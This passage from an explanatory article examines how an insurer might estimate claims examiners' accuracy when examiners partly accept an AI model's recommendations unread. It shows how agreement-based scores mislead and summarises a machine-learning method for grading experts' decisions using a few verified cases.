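| Share she accepts unread | Examiner's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Colleague's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% (95%) | 90% (90%) | 80% (80%) |
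| Half | 97.8% (92.5%) | 95.0% (90%) | 76.7% (80%) |
| Nine in ten | 99.6% (90.5%) | 99.0% (90%) | 74.5% (80%) |

The calculation treats agreement between the examiner and the model as evidence that both are accurate. The more the examiner copies the model, the more accurate both appear and the less accurate the colleague appears, even though only the colleague decided every claim independently. More claims wouldn't help, because the error doesn't come from sample size.

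The insurer can avoid this by using first judgements that an examiner records before the recommendation appears. These judgements may still not be independent of the model's. The examiner who learned from the model's training files would share its mistakes about burst pipes even if he never saw a recommendation, and the calculation would overrate both him and the model. But adjudicators could check the estimates on a modest number of claims.

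### Machine learning with a few verified cases

In most claims departments, only one examiner decides each claim, so there are no overlapping judgements to compare. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky say in *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* that having colleagues judge each other's cases is prohibitively costly in many settings. The difficulty of getting overlapping judgements is the strongest case for letting a model help to grade people. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky developed a way to rank experts from their past decisions alone, and later, with Wanxue Dong, extended it to estimate each expert's accuracy.

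Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*, combine a large record of past decisions with a small number of cases whose correct answers are known. To grade one worker, they train models on the other workers' decisions and have those models decide the worker's cases. They score the worker by agreement with the models, giving more weight to cases where the models are confident. They then use the cases with known answers to convert this score into an estimate of accuracy.

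An earlier version of the paper, *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (2021), reports a test on tax-audit data with five verified cases per worker. The method's estimates of accuracy were off by 4.1 percentage points. Estimates from the five verified cases alone were off by 14.2 points, because a worker can only score 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an insurer would need about 60 verified cases per worker to do as well without the models.

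Treating raw agreement with a single model as accuracy had the largest error, 29.5 points. That comparison is useful to anyone who blames a primitive model for the trouble with agreement scores. Both approaches compare people with models, but the successful one also uses verified answers to measure how well that agreement indicates accuracy.

But the workers in these tests hadn't seen a model's recommendation. If the insurer's examiners accept most recommendations unread, a model trained on their decisions will largely reproduce the model that made those recommendations. An examiner who deferred would agree with the new model confidently and often, while one who caught errors would look like an outlier. The verified cases might expose this, but the published tests don't show how well the method would work in this situation. It would be safer to train the model on examiners' first judgements.

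Even then, the method estimates how often an examiner is right, not how often she catches the model's errors. An examiner who is right on 95% of claims when she decides alone could catch only a tenth of the model's errors when she sees its recommendations. The insurer could use Dong and colleagues' method to learn which examiners have good judgement. It could then use the adjudicators' time this saves to check, from planted errors and claims where the examiner and the model agreed, which of those examiners still apply their judgement when they see a recommendation.
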